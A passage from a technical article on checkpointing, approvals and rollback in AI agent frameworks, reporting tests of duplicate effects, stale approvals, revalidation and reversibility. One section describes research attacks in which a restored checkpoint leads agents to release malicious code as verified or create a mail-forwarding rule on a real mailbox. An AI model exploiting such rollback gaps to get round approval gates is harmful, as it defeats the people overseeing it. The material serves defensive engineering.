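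| Honour a different answer on a fork | no | yes | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Refuse invalid state | no | yes | not tested | yes | yes |
| Use each approval once | yes for answers in sequence, no for simultaneous ones | yes | not tested | yes | yes, for repeated restores |
| Decide from stored state alone | yes | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A "yes" covers only the situations that Khan tried. For pydantic-graph it flatters the framework, for reasons that will become clear.

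### Interrupts are safer than crashes

LangGraph repeated no completed steps when a run paused for an answer and then continued, but it did repeat them after a crash. In Khan's test, the process died after a step had finished and its result was in storage. A new process resumed the run and executed the step again, so the ledger showed two effects. Khan then took a two-step run that saves to storage five times and killed it after each save. In all four cases where the run was not yet complete, finished work ran again.

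According to LangChain's documentation, if one node fails while others in the same superstep succeed, "you don't re-run the successful nodes" when you resume. In van Dongen's example of ten parallel research agents, the nine that finished would not run again if the tenth failed. Khan found that this holds if the tenth raises an error and the process survives, but not if the whole process dies.

The result also weakens LangChain's advice to wrap each side effect in a task, because, according to Khan, LangGraph reuses stored task results after an interrupt but not after a crash. Tasks are still worth using, but they can't replace idempotency keys.

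If an operator stops the record-moving agent at turn 47 by killing its process, LangGraph treats the stop as a crash. Since version 1.2.0, LangGraph has also offered what LangChain's changelog calls a "graceful shutdown". Another part of the program can request a stop, and the run then finishes its current superstep, saves a checkpoint and exits, so that it can resume later. Khan reports no test of resuming from such a stop, but it at least avoids interrupting the run after a step has taken effect and before a checkpoint records it.

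Khan killed processes while runs were waiting for approval, in all three frameworks that allowed such a wait. Each time, the pending question survived, the earlier step didn't repeat, and the approved action happened once. The firm can reasonably expect its refund request to survive a server restart over the weekend.

### A duplicate that leaves no trace

CrewAI has two features for restoring a run, and both repeated finished work in Khan's test. The test program's first step adds 1 to a counter and its second adds 10, so the correct total is 11. The second step crashes on the first attempt, and Khan then resumes the run.

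With CrewAI's persistence feature, the total was 12 instead of 11, because the first step ran again and added 1 to the saved 1. With its checkpointing feature, the total was correct, but the ledger recorded two runs of the first step here too. CrewAI had rebuilt the counter from its starting value, which hid the repetition. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice even though the program's state looked correct.

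The persistence feature has no documented guarantee about repeated steps, so Khan counts only the checkpointing result as a broken guarantee. The tested releases date from April to July 2026, and that result appeared in every one that could restore from a checkpoint.

An operator who checks a resumed run by reading only the framework's state would miss this kind of duplicate. The operator of the record-moving agent would also need to check the payment provider's records.

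### Three other ways to handle a restore

Whether LlamaIndex repeats work when it restores a run depends on how the developer writes the wait for an answer. If one step asks a question and a second step receives the answer, nothing is repeated. If a single step asks and then waits partway through, the code before the wait runs again, as the documentation warns. Both patterns are valid, but a developer who moves a refund program from the first to the second gets no error message and may not notice that the code before the wait now needs to be idempotent.

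After a crash inside a step, pydantic-graph would not load the file it had saved, so the run could not resume. A run that never resumes repeats no work, which is why Khan also requires that runs eventually finish. A crash between steps caused no problems, but most crashes would happen inside steps, because an agent spends most of its time there waiting for a model or a tool. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removes the persistence feature.

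AutoGen returns its state to the developer's program, which has to store it, so fewer of the tests applied. Restoring the same state twice caused no extra effects. When Khan altered the saved copy, AutoGen raised an error while loading it.

LangGraph did much less to catch bad state. Khan ran a step that put an empty value into a list meant to contain only text, and LangGraph saved it. If this happened in the last step, there was no warning. If it happened earlier, an error appeared one superstep later, and from then on the functions for reading the run's history also failed, so an operator couldn't use them to investigate the problem.

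### A "no" that acts like a "yes"

To test forks, Khan paused a LangGraph run at a yes-or-no question and answered yes, then went back to the same checkpoint and answered no. The second run behaved as if the answer had been yes. This happened with all three storage options and all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

This also happened with real models, when Khan had agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 request a tool that needed approval. After the first approval, the tool correctly ran once. Khan then returned to the checkpoint with an edited decision, but LangGraph reused the first decision in all 80 runs. In the version Khan describes in detail, the tool ran a second time with the old value.

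If the record-moving agent's operator approved the $45 refund, then changed their mind, went back to turn 90 and answered "no", the customer could receive another $45. An idempotency key on the payment would probably prevent the second payment, but the agent would still continue as though the operator had agreed.

LangGraph stores the second answer but uses the first. Khan traced the problem to a few lines of source code. When LangGraph prepares to run the node, it looks for an answer already recorded for that task and finds the first one. This works when the same answer arrives twice, but fails when someone wants to change the answer.

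In the forum thread *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, a user of the JavaScript version asks how to go back and answer an interrupt differently. The advice is to return to the earlier checkpoint and send the new answer with the interrupt's ID. Khan found that this method fails in the same way in the Python version.

LangGraph's developers have worked on related problems. According to LangChain's changelog, replays stopped reusing stale answers in version 1.1.0, and NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.1.7* lists a further fix for going back to an interrupted node. Khan saw the failure in 1.1.0 and in two releases after the second fix, so those changes presumably dealt with other cases.

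LlamaIndex passed its version of this test. Khan restored one saved run twice, answered yes to one copy and no to the other, and each copy followed its own answer. The two frameworks' results aren't fully comparable, because LlamaIndex gives the caller a complete copy of the saved run, which keeps the two answers separate, whereas LangGraph keeps both branches in one stored history.

### One approval, sixteen effects

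Suppose the firm's approval page runs on several servers, and two managers click "approve" at almost the same moment on different servers. The server that receives each click starts a process that loads the waiting run and passes on a "yes". Khan confirmed that LangGraph ignores a second "yes" that arrives after the run is over. But when two processes answered together, the approved effect happened twice in all ten trials, with no error in either process.

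LangGraph checks that the question is still open, runs the node, and only then durably records that someone has answered. Any process that checks before then will also find the question open. Database researchers call this a lost update. Changing the database doesn't fix it, since Khan got the same result with SQLite and PostgreSQL.

Khan then varied the number of processes from 2 to 16 and spread their arrival over as much as 25 milliseconds. The 400 trials should have produced 400 effects but produced 2,628. If every process had fired the effect, the total would have been 2,640 (my arithmetic), so 99.5% of the processes fired it. With 16 processes starting together, one approval produced 16 effects in every trial. The pattern was nearly the same on a computer with a single processor core, so the duplication doesn't depend on the processes running at the same instant.

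How long the risk lasts depends on how long the approved step takes. Khan had four processes answer the same question and added a delay to the step, like one a slow payment service might cause. The table gives the percentage of processes that fired the effect, which should be 25% (one of the four).

| Delay added to the step | All at once | Spread over 0.1 s | Over 0.5 s | Over 1 s | Over 3 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
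| None | 100 | 40 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.5 seconds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 38 |
| 2 seconds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

If the refund service takes two seconds to reply, a second click during that time will usually cause a second refund. The risk could last much longer for a step that calls a language model before it acts. Khan ran this part of the test on only one machine, but a separate test with two machines on a slow connection also produced two effects in each of ten trials.

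When the two answers differed, each process acted on its own answer. LangGraph's stored history afterwards showed only one branch, so only the ledger showed the duplicate, as with CrewAI.

In *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, the user bharatnpti reports a related problem in which the second process is intentional. bharatnpti froze one worker in the middle of a model call and let another take over and finish the run. When the first worker was unfrozen, it saved its own checkpoint, which LangGraph then treated as the latest. The second worker had already returned an answer to its caller, and that answer no longer matched the stored run. Neither worker reported an error.

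This matters because freezing a process is one way to pause an agent. If the system mistakes the frozen worker for a dead one and starts a replacement, unfreezing the first worker can undo the replacement's work. LangGraph has a test suite for storage software, but bharatnpti found that all 89 of its checks use a single writer. A storage layer deliberately written to accept any number of writers got the top rating. Someone replying in the thread called this "a real gap" and suggested filing an issue.

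### Why a retry and a fork have to look different

Two of the six rules can conflict when an answer arrives twice. If the network resent it, the framework must ignore the second copy. If the operator resent it to start a second branch from the same point, the framework must start that branch and carry out the approved effect once on it. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly unless the message contains something that distinguishes them.

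If the operator answers "yes" at turn 90, the refund goes out, and a second "yes" then arrives for the same checkpoint, the second message could be a retry or a request for a fork. Everything the framework can observe (the stored state, the message and the time) could be the same in both cases. A framework that follows fixed rules would then do the same thing in both, so it would be wrong in one of them.

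Choosing at random doesn't help. Let $p$ be the probability that the framework starts a new branch. It is then wrong with probability at least $p$ if the message is a retry, and at least $1-p$ if it is a fork. Since

$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

at least one of those probabilities is ½ or more.

The proof no longer applies if the system adds information, such as a request ID, a flag that means "fork", or a separate address for starting branches. It also does not apply if the system rules out one of the cases, for example by forbidding forks with the same answer.

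According to LangGraph's documentation, an answer sent to an earlier checkpoint can either create a branch or replay the run and ask the question again. Khan does not blame this ambiguity for the failed fork test, because LangGraph's behavior was wrong under either meaning. A retry should have had no effect and a fork should have followed the new answer, but LangGraph reran the step with the old answer.

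Similarly, a LangGraph node has no supported way to find out that it is resuming. Anthony asked about this in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, since knowing would help with side effects that should happen only once per run. Anthony found an internal flag that LangGraph sets on resume, but LangGraph also sets it when retrying a failed node.

### Where a repair has to go

Khan also wrote REMIT, a repair add-on that sits between LangGraph and its storage. It handles invalid state by checking each checkpoint before saving it. The other repairs were harder because they didn't work in the obvious place.

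To stop two processes from using one approval, Khan first had REMIT refuse the second process when it tried to save its answer. But LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the node is already running, so the second process got the error only after it had carried out the approved action. Storage errors can also disappear without any record, as they did in 28 of the 56 configurations in which bharatnpti made the storage layer raise an error.

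Khan then moved the check to the moment when LangGraph loads the waiting run. The first process to load it adds a row to a shared table that allows only one row per approval. The second process can't add a row, so REMIT stops it before the node starts. With this change, the approved effect happened once in every trial, on both databases and with the processes on two machines. The fork repair works at the same point. When the caller addresses an earlier checkpoint, REMIT hides the old answer so that LangGraph uses the new one.

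When the approval check is on, looking at a waiting run uses up its approval, because LangGraph uses the same function to load a run for execution and for inspection. A supervisor's dashboard that displayed the pending refund could prevent anyone from approving it. Programs can mark a request as inspection only, but every program that reads the run has to do so, so Khan leaves the check off by default.

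REMIT added less than 5% to the time of an ordinary interrupt and resume. Khan has mathematical proofs for parts of its core, but no proof connects the full model to the compiled program, and the tests didn't cover a network that splits in two. The reported repairs cover forks, invalid state and simultaneous approvals, but not repeated work after a crash, which may be the most common of the four problems for an unattended agent.

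Khan ran a similar workload on DBOS, a durable-execution library that records steps in a database. DBOS didn't repeat a finished step after the process was killed, it followed a new answer on a fork, and it ignored a repeated answer to a finished run. It has a separate command for forking and accepts an idempotency key with each answer, which together provide the information that the proof requires. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, but the delay probably doesn't matter when the approval takes a whole weekend to arrive. The comparison didn't include simultaneous answers, the test LangGraph failed most dramatically, so it doesn't show whether DBOS handles them correctly.

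### LangGraph since the tests

LangGraph has changed since July. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 1.2.20, from November 5, which adds a strict mode that refuses stale answers to interrupts. The version also gives each interrupt in a task its own ID, which should make it easier to match answers to questions when a node asks more than one. Strict mode seems to address late duplicate answers, but it may not help with simultaneous ones. When two answers arrive together, the question is still open and neither is stale, so strict mode would help only if LangGraph checks and closes the question in a single operation.

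None of the November releases up to 1.2.24 lists a fix for the fork failure or for repeated work after a crash. According to LangChain, LangGraph has been able to validate a person's answer since version 1.2.12. This would catch "forty-five" typed where the program expected a number, but it doesn't check what a node writes to the run's state, which is where Khan's invalid value came from.

Meanwhile the firm could handle the approval outside LangGraph. LangChain describes a pattern for firms that approve and carry out work in an outside system. One node submits the refund as a job and saves the job's ID, and a separate node waits. When someone resumes the run, the agent treats the message only as a sign that the operator has returned, and looks up the job to check whether the refund is approved. If two managers clicked at once, the agent would look up the same job twice. The submission still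 needs an idempotency key, because LangGraph could submit the job again after a crash.

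## Why can an agent restored correctly still act wrongly?

Even if the firm avoids every framework failure described so far, the record-moving agent can still make a mistake when it resumes on Monday. Its conversation, files and test server are exactly as they were on Friday, and nothing runs twice, but its information about the world is three days old. Rolling back can also combine states from different moments in a run, such as a passing test result and code that never passed the test.

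### Three days later

On Friday the agent asked to refund $45 to customer 20714. Over the weekend, the billing team might correct the customer's price so that the firm owes only $30, or a support worker might pay the refund by hand. The manager who approves refunds might also change departments but still have a working link to the approval page. The saved state reflects none of these changes, so if the manager clicks "approve" on Monday, a harness that continues without checking for them will send $45.

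An agent may read or check something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, a term from programming. The gap usually lasts seconds, but a pause can stretch it to days. Some agents face long gaps even if nobody pauses them. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes an agent whose supplier may raise its price while the agent waits for goods it has already ordered.

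The remedy is revalidation, which means checking just before an action that the facts behind it still hold. For the refund, the harness should do this twice. It should refresh the request before the manager sees it, so that the manager decides using Monday's facts, and check again just before the payment, in case the manager's answer has sat in a queue.

Some designs make the second check automatic. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that puts an approved action through all the checks a new action faces, including those on the agent's status and permissions. It skips only the approval request and the deduction from the agent's resource budget, since the person has already answered the request and the system reserved the resources when it put the action on hold. *Faramesh* (2026) has a similar rule. A person's approval updates the system's state but doesn't itself authorize anything,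 and the system then evaluates the action again. With either design, if the firm withdrew a permission from the agent on Saturday, approving the refund on Monday wouldn't restore it. The firm would also need to check the manager's current authority when the answer arrives.

### Where the second check belongs

If the harness reads the refund record and then pays in a separate step, the record can still change in between. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by running sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database. The operations were ones an agent might carry out on a firm's systems, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. Just before the agent's write, a second program changed something. Some changes made the operation unsafe, as when a data snapshot that the agent was about to promote failed its validation. Others, such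 as an update to an audit field, made no difference.

| Check before the write | Unsafe writes, % of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5 | 0 |
| A check, then a separate write | 45.5 | 0 |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0 | 100 |
| Write only if the record's version number is the same | 0 | 80 |
| Write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0 | 0 |

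Harmful changes made up five of the eleven test conditions, or 45.5% of trials, so the separate check stopped none of them. The last three methods work because the database makes the check and the write in a single operation. If the firm keeps its refunds in a table, the harness could use the last method like this:

```sql
UPDATE refunds SET status = 'sending'
WHERE id = 3107 AND status = 'due' AND amount = 45;
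```

If a support worker has already paid the refund, or billing has changed the amount, no row matches and the database changes nothing. The harness detects this and doesn't contact the payment provider. This check only works if support staff record their refunds in the same table.

The trials in the table timed each change to occur at the worst possible moment. When changes came at random times, a separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while in one busy setting 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe. Rechecking the records just before paying would therefore remove most of the risk that built up over the weekend, even if the firm can't combine the check with the payment.

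The weakness of checking conditions is that someone has to list them. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, including a role granted after its approval had expired, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three, including the expired approval, because those changes also altered the record's version number. For an occasional refund, the firm might prefer the version check, since a false alarm only means asking the manager one more question. Checking conditions would probably work better for thousands of address records that other programs constantly update.

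The harness, not the model, should store the version number. In the experiments, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the harness relied on the number that the model wrote into its request, compared with none when the harness stored the number. In 43.7% of its requests, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the write went ahead.

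The message the harness sends after blocking a write also affects whether the agent tries the unsafe write again. Agents told only that the version had changed, and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried 48.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for agents told which condition had failed and what the current value was. These were small open models, so the firm's model might do better with the vaguer message, but the fuller one is easy to provide.

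### How long should an approval last?

If the manager approves the refund on Friday and the operator then pauses the agent until Monday, the approval is three days old when the agent resumes. A time limit is an imperfect test of whether it's still valid. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studied approvals in software that adjusts itself to changing conditions. After the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on which of five test environments the software was in. The paper proposes a "freshness contract", which gives each approval a rule for whether it is still valid at the moment of use and a fallback if it isn't. The refund's approval could stay valid as long as the customer and amount are unchanged and the refund is unpaid. Otherwise, the agent would ask the manager again.

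A time limit is still useful in case the rule misses something, but a very short one can backfire. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to reauthorize too often get tired and grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. A long limit, though, can leave a permission valid after its task is complete.

Under European payment rules, the code that a payer enters for a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either one makes the code invalid. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents. They say that an approval should cover one exact action, expire, and carry a unique number so that it can work only once.

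In an audit of ten agent tools, Kodathala and colleagues found five that accept an approval only once during a run but accept it again after someone rolls the run back: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. These tools keep the record of used approvals in the state that the rollback restores, so the rollback erases it. The approval gates in CrewAI and AutoGen avoid this by requiring a new approval for every call. Developers can fix the problem themselves by storing approvals, each with its own number, outside the state that the rollback restores.

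EffectMatch, a system described in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), ties each approval to the current state, an expiry time and a single execution. It marks the approval as used before the action starts, so a crash can't make it available again. But if the crash comes before the refund goes out, the manager has to approve the refund again.

### States that never existed together

After a clean pause, the main danger is that the outside world has changed. Rollback creates others. As the first section described, a rolled-back run combines saved state from time $c$ with the outside world at the later time $r$. Guanlong Wu and colleagues say that a safe recovery has to preserve "execution continuity". The states, decisions, assumptions and effects that matter for security have to fit together as they could have in a run that never rolled back. The researchers identify five ways in which this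 can fail:

- The checkpoint misses something the agent needs. An agent checks a deployment file and records that it passed, but after a crash it gets back the original file, which nobody has checked.
- The checkpoint combines different moments. The saved conversation reports that the tests passed, but the saved files date from before the fix that made them pass.
- The outside world has changed. A saved mailing list still includes an employee who has left, and the agent sends that person confidential documents.
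- A random step runs again with a new result. A random sample of tests finds a defect, but after a rollback a new sample misses it, and the agent releases the software.
- The agent loses its record of an external effect. It creates a cloud credential, rolls back and creates another, leaving the first one active with nobody keeping track of it.

The third failure has a simple formal definition. Let $\Gamma(s, W)$ equal 1 if the assumptions in a saved state $s$ hold in the outside world $W$, and 0 if they don't. The agent has a problem when

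$$\Gamma(s, W(c)) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad \Gamma(s, W(r)) = 0$$

Revalidation means working out $\Gamma$ again at time $r$. This is hard in practice because nobody has a full list of the assumptions in 89 turns of conversation, just as nobody had a full list of hazards for the database guards.

### Three demonstrations

Wu and colleagues showed three of these failures in working systems. In each case an attacker could influence part of the task or a connected service, but the checkpoints were genuine and the restore worked as designed.

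The first involved Hermes, a general-purpose agent that takes a snapshot of a project's files before it changes them. The agent removed malicious code from a repository, and the cleaned version passed a security check. A rollback then restored the files from before the cleanup, but the agent still had the passing result. Because nothing tied that result to the version that had passed, the agent released the malicious version as verified.

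In the second, Cline was setting up a mail-forwarding rule on a disposable test mailbox. The mail service applied each new rule to whichever mailbox was active in the current session. Restoring Cline's task history took the agent back to a point where it still had to create the rule, but by then the active mailbox was a real one. Cline therefore created the rule there, and it forwarded real emails. The authorization depended on which mailbox was active, a setting in the mail service that the checkpoint didn't cover.

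In the third demonstration, a LangGraph run paid an invoice twice under one approval. The first payment had gone through, but the step hadn't finished, so the latest checkpoint still showed the invoice as approved and waiting for payment. When the run resumed, it paid again. The approval should have depended on whether the payment had already happened, but only the payment service had a record of that.

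### How often the pieces fail to match

The team then looked for the five failures in ordinary tasks with no attacker. They took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which covers operating systems, databases and a simulated household. Each of five frameworks ran all 347 tasks, making 1,735 runs. They chose one checkpoint at random from each run, restored it with the framework's own mechanism and checked for the five failures. The table gives the percentage of runs in which they confirmed each failure, calculated from their counts.

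| | Missing state | Mixed moments | Changed outside world | New random result | Forgotten effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | 86 | 0 | 29 | 66 | 5 |
| CrewAI | 95 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Hermes | 73 | 69 | 13 | 63 | 3 |
| Cline | 82 | 72 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | under 1 |
| All runs | 67 | 28 | 11 | 68 | 2 |

The pattern follows from what each framework saves. LangGraph and CrewAI don't save files, so their checkpoints are often incomplete. Hermes and Cline do, but they can restore files and conversation to different moments. E2B captures files and memory together and had neither problem. CrewAI's zero for the outside world deserves less credit because its checkpoints dated from the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything from outside. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a security ranking, since the frameworks save at different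 times.

The researchers counted a mismatch if it involved something that could change the task's outcome, whether or not it did any harm, so these figures don't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks end badly. For the random results, they ran the steps after the checkpoint three more times and looked for a different path, which is easy to find with a language model. Still, when they picked 30 of the mismatches and tried to build an attack on each, they succeeded every time.

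Two of the columns probably understate the risk for the record-moving agent. Forgotten effects were rare because few of the tasks did anything lasting outside the sandbox, but this agent writes to a remote database and pays refunds. The outside world also had less time to change during a benchmark run than it would over a weekend.

Some of the mismatches come from wording in the saved state. The researchers found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the agent notes on Friday that it has copied all orders up to now, the note means something different when read on Monday. A harness can reduce this problem by saving exact times, names and version numbers. Replays also diverged when the saved state left the next step open, for example by not specifying whether to edit or test first. Saving the planned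 order of steps and the test for success helps with this.

### Keeping a record that rollback can't erase

Choosing when to save did not solve the problem of forgotten effects in a test by Wu and colleagues. They ran 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or created and updated resources, and made each one fail between the action and the save. When the action came first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated something it had already done. When the save came first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent had a record of an action that never happened and skipped it.

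Idempotency keys help, but rollback can defeat them. The refund's key is `run7-turn90`. If the operator rolls back to turn 60 and the agent takes fewer turns the second time, it might request the same refund at turn 88. The key would then be `run7-turn88`, and the payment provider would treat it as a new request. Keys that the model makes up are no better. In *ACRFence*'s experiments with a simulated bank and cloud provider, the agent made up a new reference after each restore, and all ten restores led to a duplicate, while ten runs without a restore produced none.

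*ACRFence* proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions between the agent and its tools, where a rollback can't erase it. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log. If the agent asks for the same refund again, it gets the original receipt and no money moves. If it asks to pay a different customer, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The system also warns the agent before it tries to reuse a one-time permission.

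The researchers haven't built this system, so nobody knows how well the comparison would work. The small model could misjudge a request, or an attacker could mislead it. Even a careful person would find it hard to judge two genuine $45 refunds to the same customer. But services can already use one part of the defense, a list of used one-time permissions. A service that kept this list rejected a reused permission, while one that checked only the permission's signature accepted it again in both trials.

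### Deciding whether to roll back at all

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, by testing whether a rollback makes sense before allowing it. It deals with rolling back one part of a task while keeping the work that came after it. In its example, an agent looks up three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, then picks a time and sends invitations. If the calendar data was out of date, the agent can repeat the first part, but the invitations have already gone out and may name a time that is no longer among the proposed times.

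DART allows a partial rollback only if it can identify exactly which part failed, no finished later work has used that part's output, and the rules for that part permit undoing its effects. It then returns to the latest checkpoint that meets these conditions. If there isn't one, it runs the whole task again.

DART allowed 35 of 47 recoveries and blocked the other 12, and the researchers' audit found no mistakes in these decisions. In a scheduling test where a restore based on LangGraph's checkpoints failed, DART succeeded after repeating one step, while a full rerun took a median of 25.5 steps.

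But people have to review and write down in advance where each part begins and ends, what it passes on and which effects it may undo. That is feasible for booking meetings, but much harder for an agent that works out its own plan over 120 turns. DART also responds only to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, so it wouldn't detect the outdated calendar in its own example unless something else, such as an operator, reported it.

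Rerunning the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as safe but wasteful, is safe only if the tools tolerate repeated calls. In the calendar example, a rerun would send everyone a second invitation, so this fallback also needs a log of past effects.

### Permissions that stay revoked

Checkpoints can also bring back old permissions. *Agent libOS*, as an earlier section explained, removes revoked and expired ones when it forks a run. If $P_c$ is the saved set and $P_r$ is the set in force at the time of the fork, then

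$$P_{\text{fork}} \subseteq P_c \cap P_r$$

The fork also loses any permission with a limited number of uses, even if some uses remain. Otherwise, ten forks from one checkpoint could each use the same one-time approval. The operator may have to approve some things again, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

In 33 scripted tasks, the full system allowed none of 119 effects to happen without authorization. With the fork rule switched off, one of 120 was unauthorized. The rule therefore prevented one unauthorized effect, which is weak evidence of how much it would matter in practice.

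The rule can't restrict programs that act outside the system's controls, and the system doesn't reverse external effects. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a refund went out, *Agent libOS* marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't retry automatically. Unless the payment service offers a receipt that the system can look up, someone at the firm has to check whether the refund was sent.

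## Which of an agent's actions can be undone after it is stopped?

Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. Suppose the operator stops the record-moving agent at turn 95 after noticing that it has confused two customers with the same surname. By then the agent has overwritten one customer's file in the sandbox, paid the $45 refund to the wrong person and emailed one customer's new address to the other.

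The firm can restore the file exactly from a snapshot. It can't undo the payment, but it can compensate for it with a later action, such as adding $45 to that customer's next bill. Someone then has to explain the confusing bill to the customer. Sending the email is irreversible, because deleting the firm's copy won't make the recipient forget the address.

### Five levels of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns these distinctions into a scale called Reversibility Classes. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, and whoever is undoing the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. It also requires that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state, so restoring a backup can't undo a leak.

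| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example from the record-moving job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Reading a customer's record |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify someone | Editing a file that has a snapshot |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Paying a refund that the firm can bill back |
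| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Locking customers out of their accounts |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act alone | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger |

The researchers rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 of the tools R0, meaning they change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 restorable. These counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and an agent may edit hundreds of files for every email it sends. The ratings also start from the worst a tool can do, though some narrower uses are rated lower.

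The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 of them a level. Only 75 matched the original ratings, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately included every tool at R1 and R2, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole list. Sufi kept 30 of the 34 sampled R4 ratings but only one of the 31 R1 ratings. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A firm should therefore be more suspicious of a rating that means an action is easy to undo than of one that means undoing it can't be relied on.

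### When undoing erases someone else's work

Restoring an old state can destroy legitimate work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of removing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had also edited the file. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later edit in all eight cases. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left all eight files for a person to resolve. The third method merged the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict for a person to resolve when both had changed the same line.

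The same problem occurred in a small database. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared it with its original state would have passed.

These were small tests with made-up data, chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, and no two edits happened at the same moment. They show what can go wrong but not how often. After a weekend's pause, restoring the whole customer database to Friday's state would erase every correction the support team had made since.

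A conditional write, like the one that guarded the refund, avoids this. In another test, the researchers reversed a database change only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the row when someone had changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the same one.

### Joining snapshots to compensating actions

Few agent systems support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. The snapshots described earlier cover only files and processes in the sandbox, so the remote database needs a separate rollback mechanism.

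*Planarian* combines the two by linking its snapshots of the sandbox to a log of compensating actions for remote services. The agent sends its database requests through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service. If the agent asks to change 500 addresses, the proxy turns the request into a single transaction that copies the current values of the rows, makes the change, and records which rows it affected. To undo the request later, *Planarian* writes the old values back and deletes any rows that the agent added.

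Each snapshot stores a position in this log. When the operator rolls back, Planarian stops the sandbox and undoes every later database request, starting with the most recent because the agent may have changed the same row twice. Planarian then restores the files and processes. It keeps the agent's conversation and adds a description of the restored state and what happened after the snapshot, so the agent doesn't forget what it tried.

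The researchers measured the added time by replaying agents' recorded tool calls with and without Planarian. Taking a snapshot after every tool call with Planarian added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software-configuration tasks. Saving a full snapshot each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. In a third test, of 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database, taking a snapshot after every request and rolling back both the sandbox and the database added 3%. The additional database work made each request take 1.3 times as long, but it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total time because most of that time was spent waiting for the model.

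The prototype is thus limited by which actions it can undo, not by its speed. It can compensate only for database requests written in SQL, the standard database language, and it rejects requests that it can't make reversible. The record-moving agent could move its records through the proxy but would need another route to pay refunds or send email, and nothing would undo those. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, but the firm's support staff correct addresses all day. If one of them fixed a row after the agent had changed it, writing the old values back would presumably erase the correction, as the snapshots did in the file tests. To prevent this, the proxy could first check that the row still holds the agent's value. Planarian also bars a fork from using any service that can compensate but can't keep separate branches, so that two branches don't overwrite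 each other's data.

### Compensate afterwards or hold back beforehand?

Planarian's log resembles a saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. If the trip falls through, a saga can cancel the bookings, perhaps for a fee, but can't recall the email. The paper's system, also called Atomix, makes the bookings immediately because the agent needs real confirmations and the system can cancel the bookings later. It queues the email, tells the agent it has done so, and sends the email only when the related actions are complete and no earlier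 work can still conflict with them. If the job fails first, Atomix discards the email.

The test used a workflow that should have been abandoned before its email went out. It covered five reasons for abandoning the workflow, such as a tool failure or a timeout, with 100 trials of each.

| Recovery method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
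| Atomix, holding the email | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

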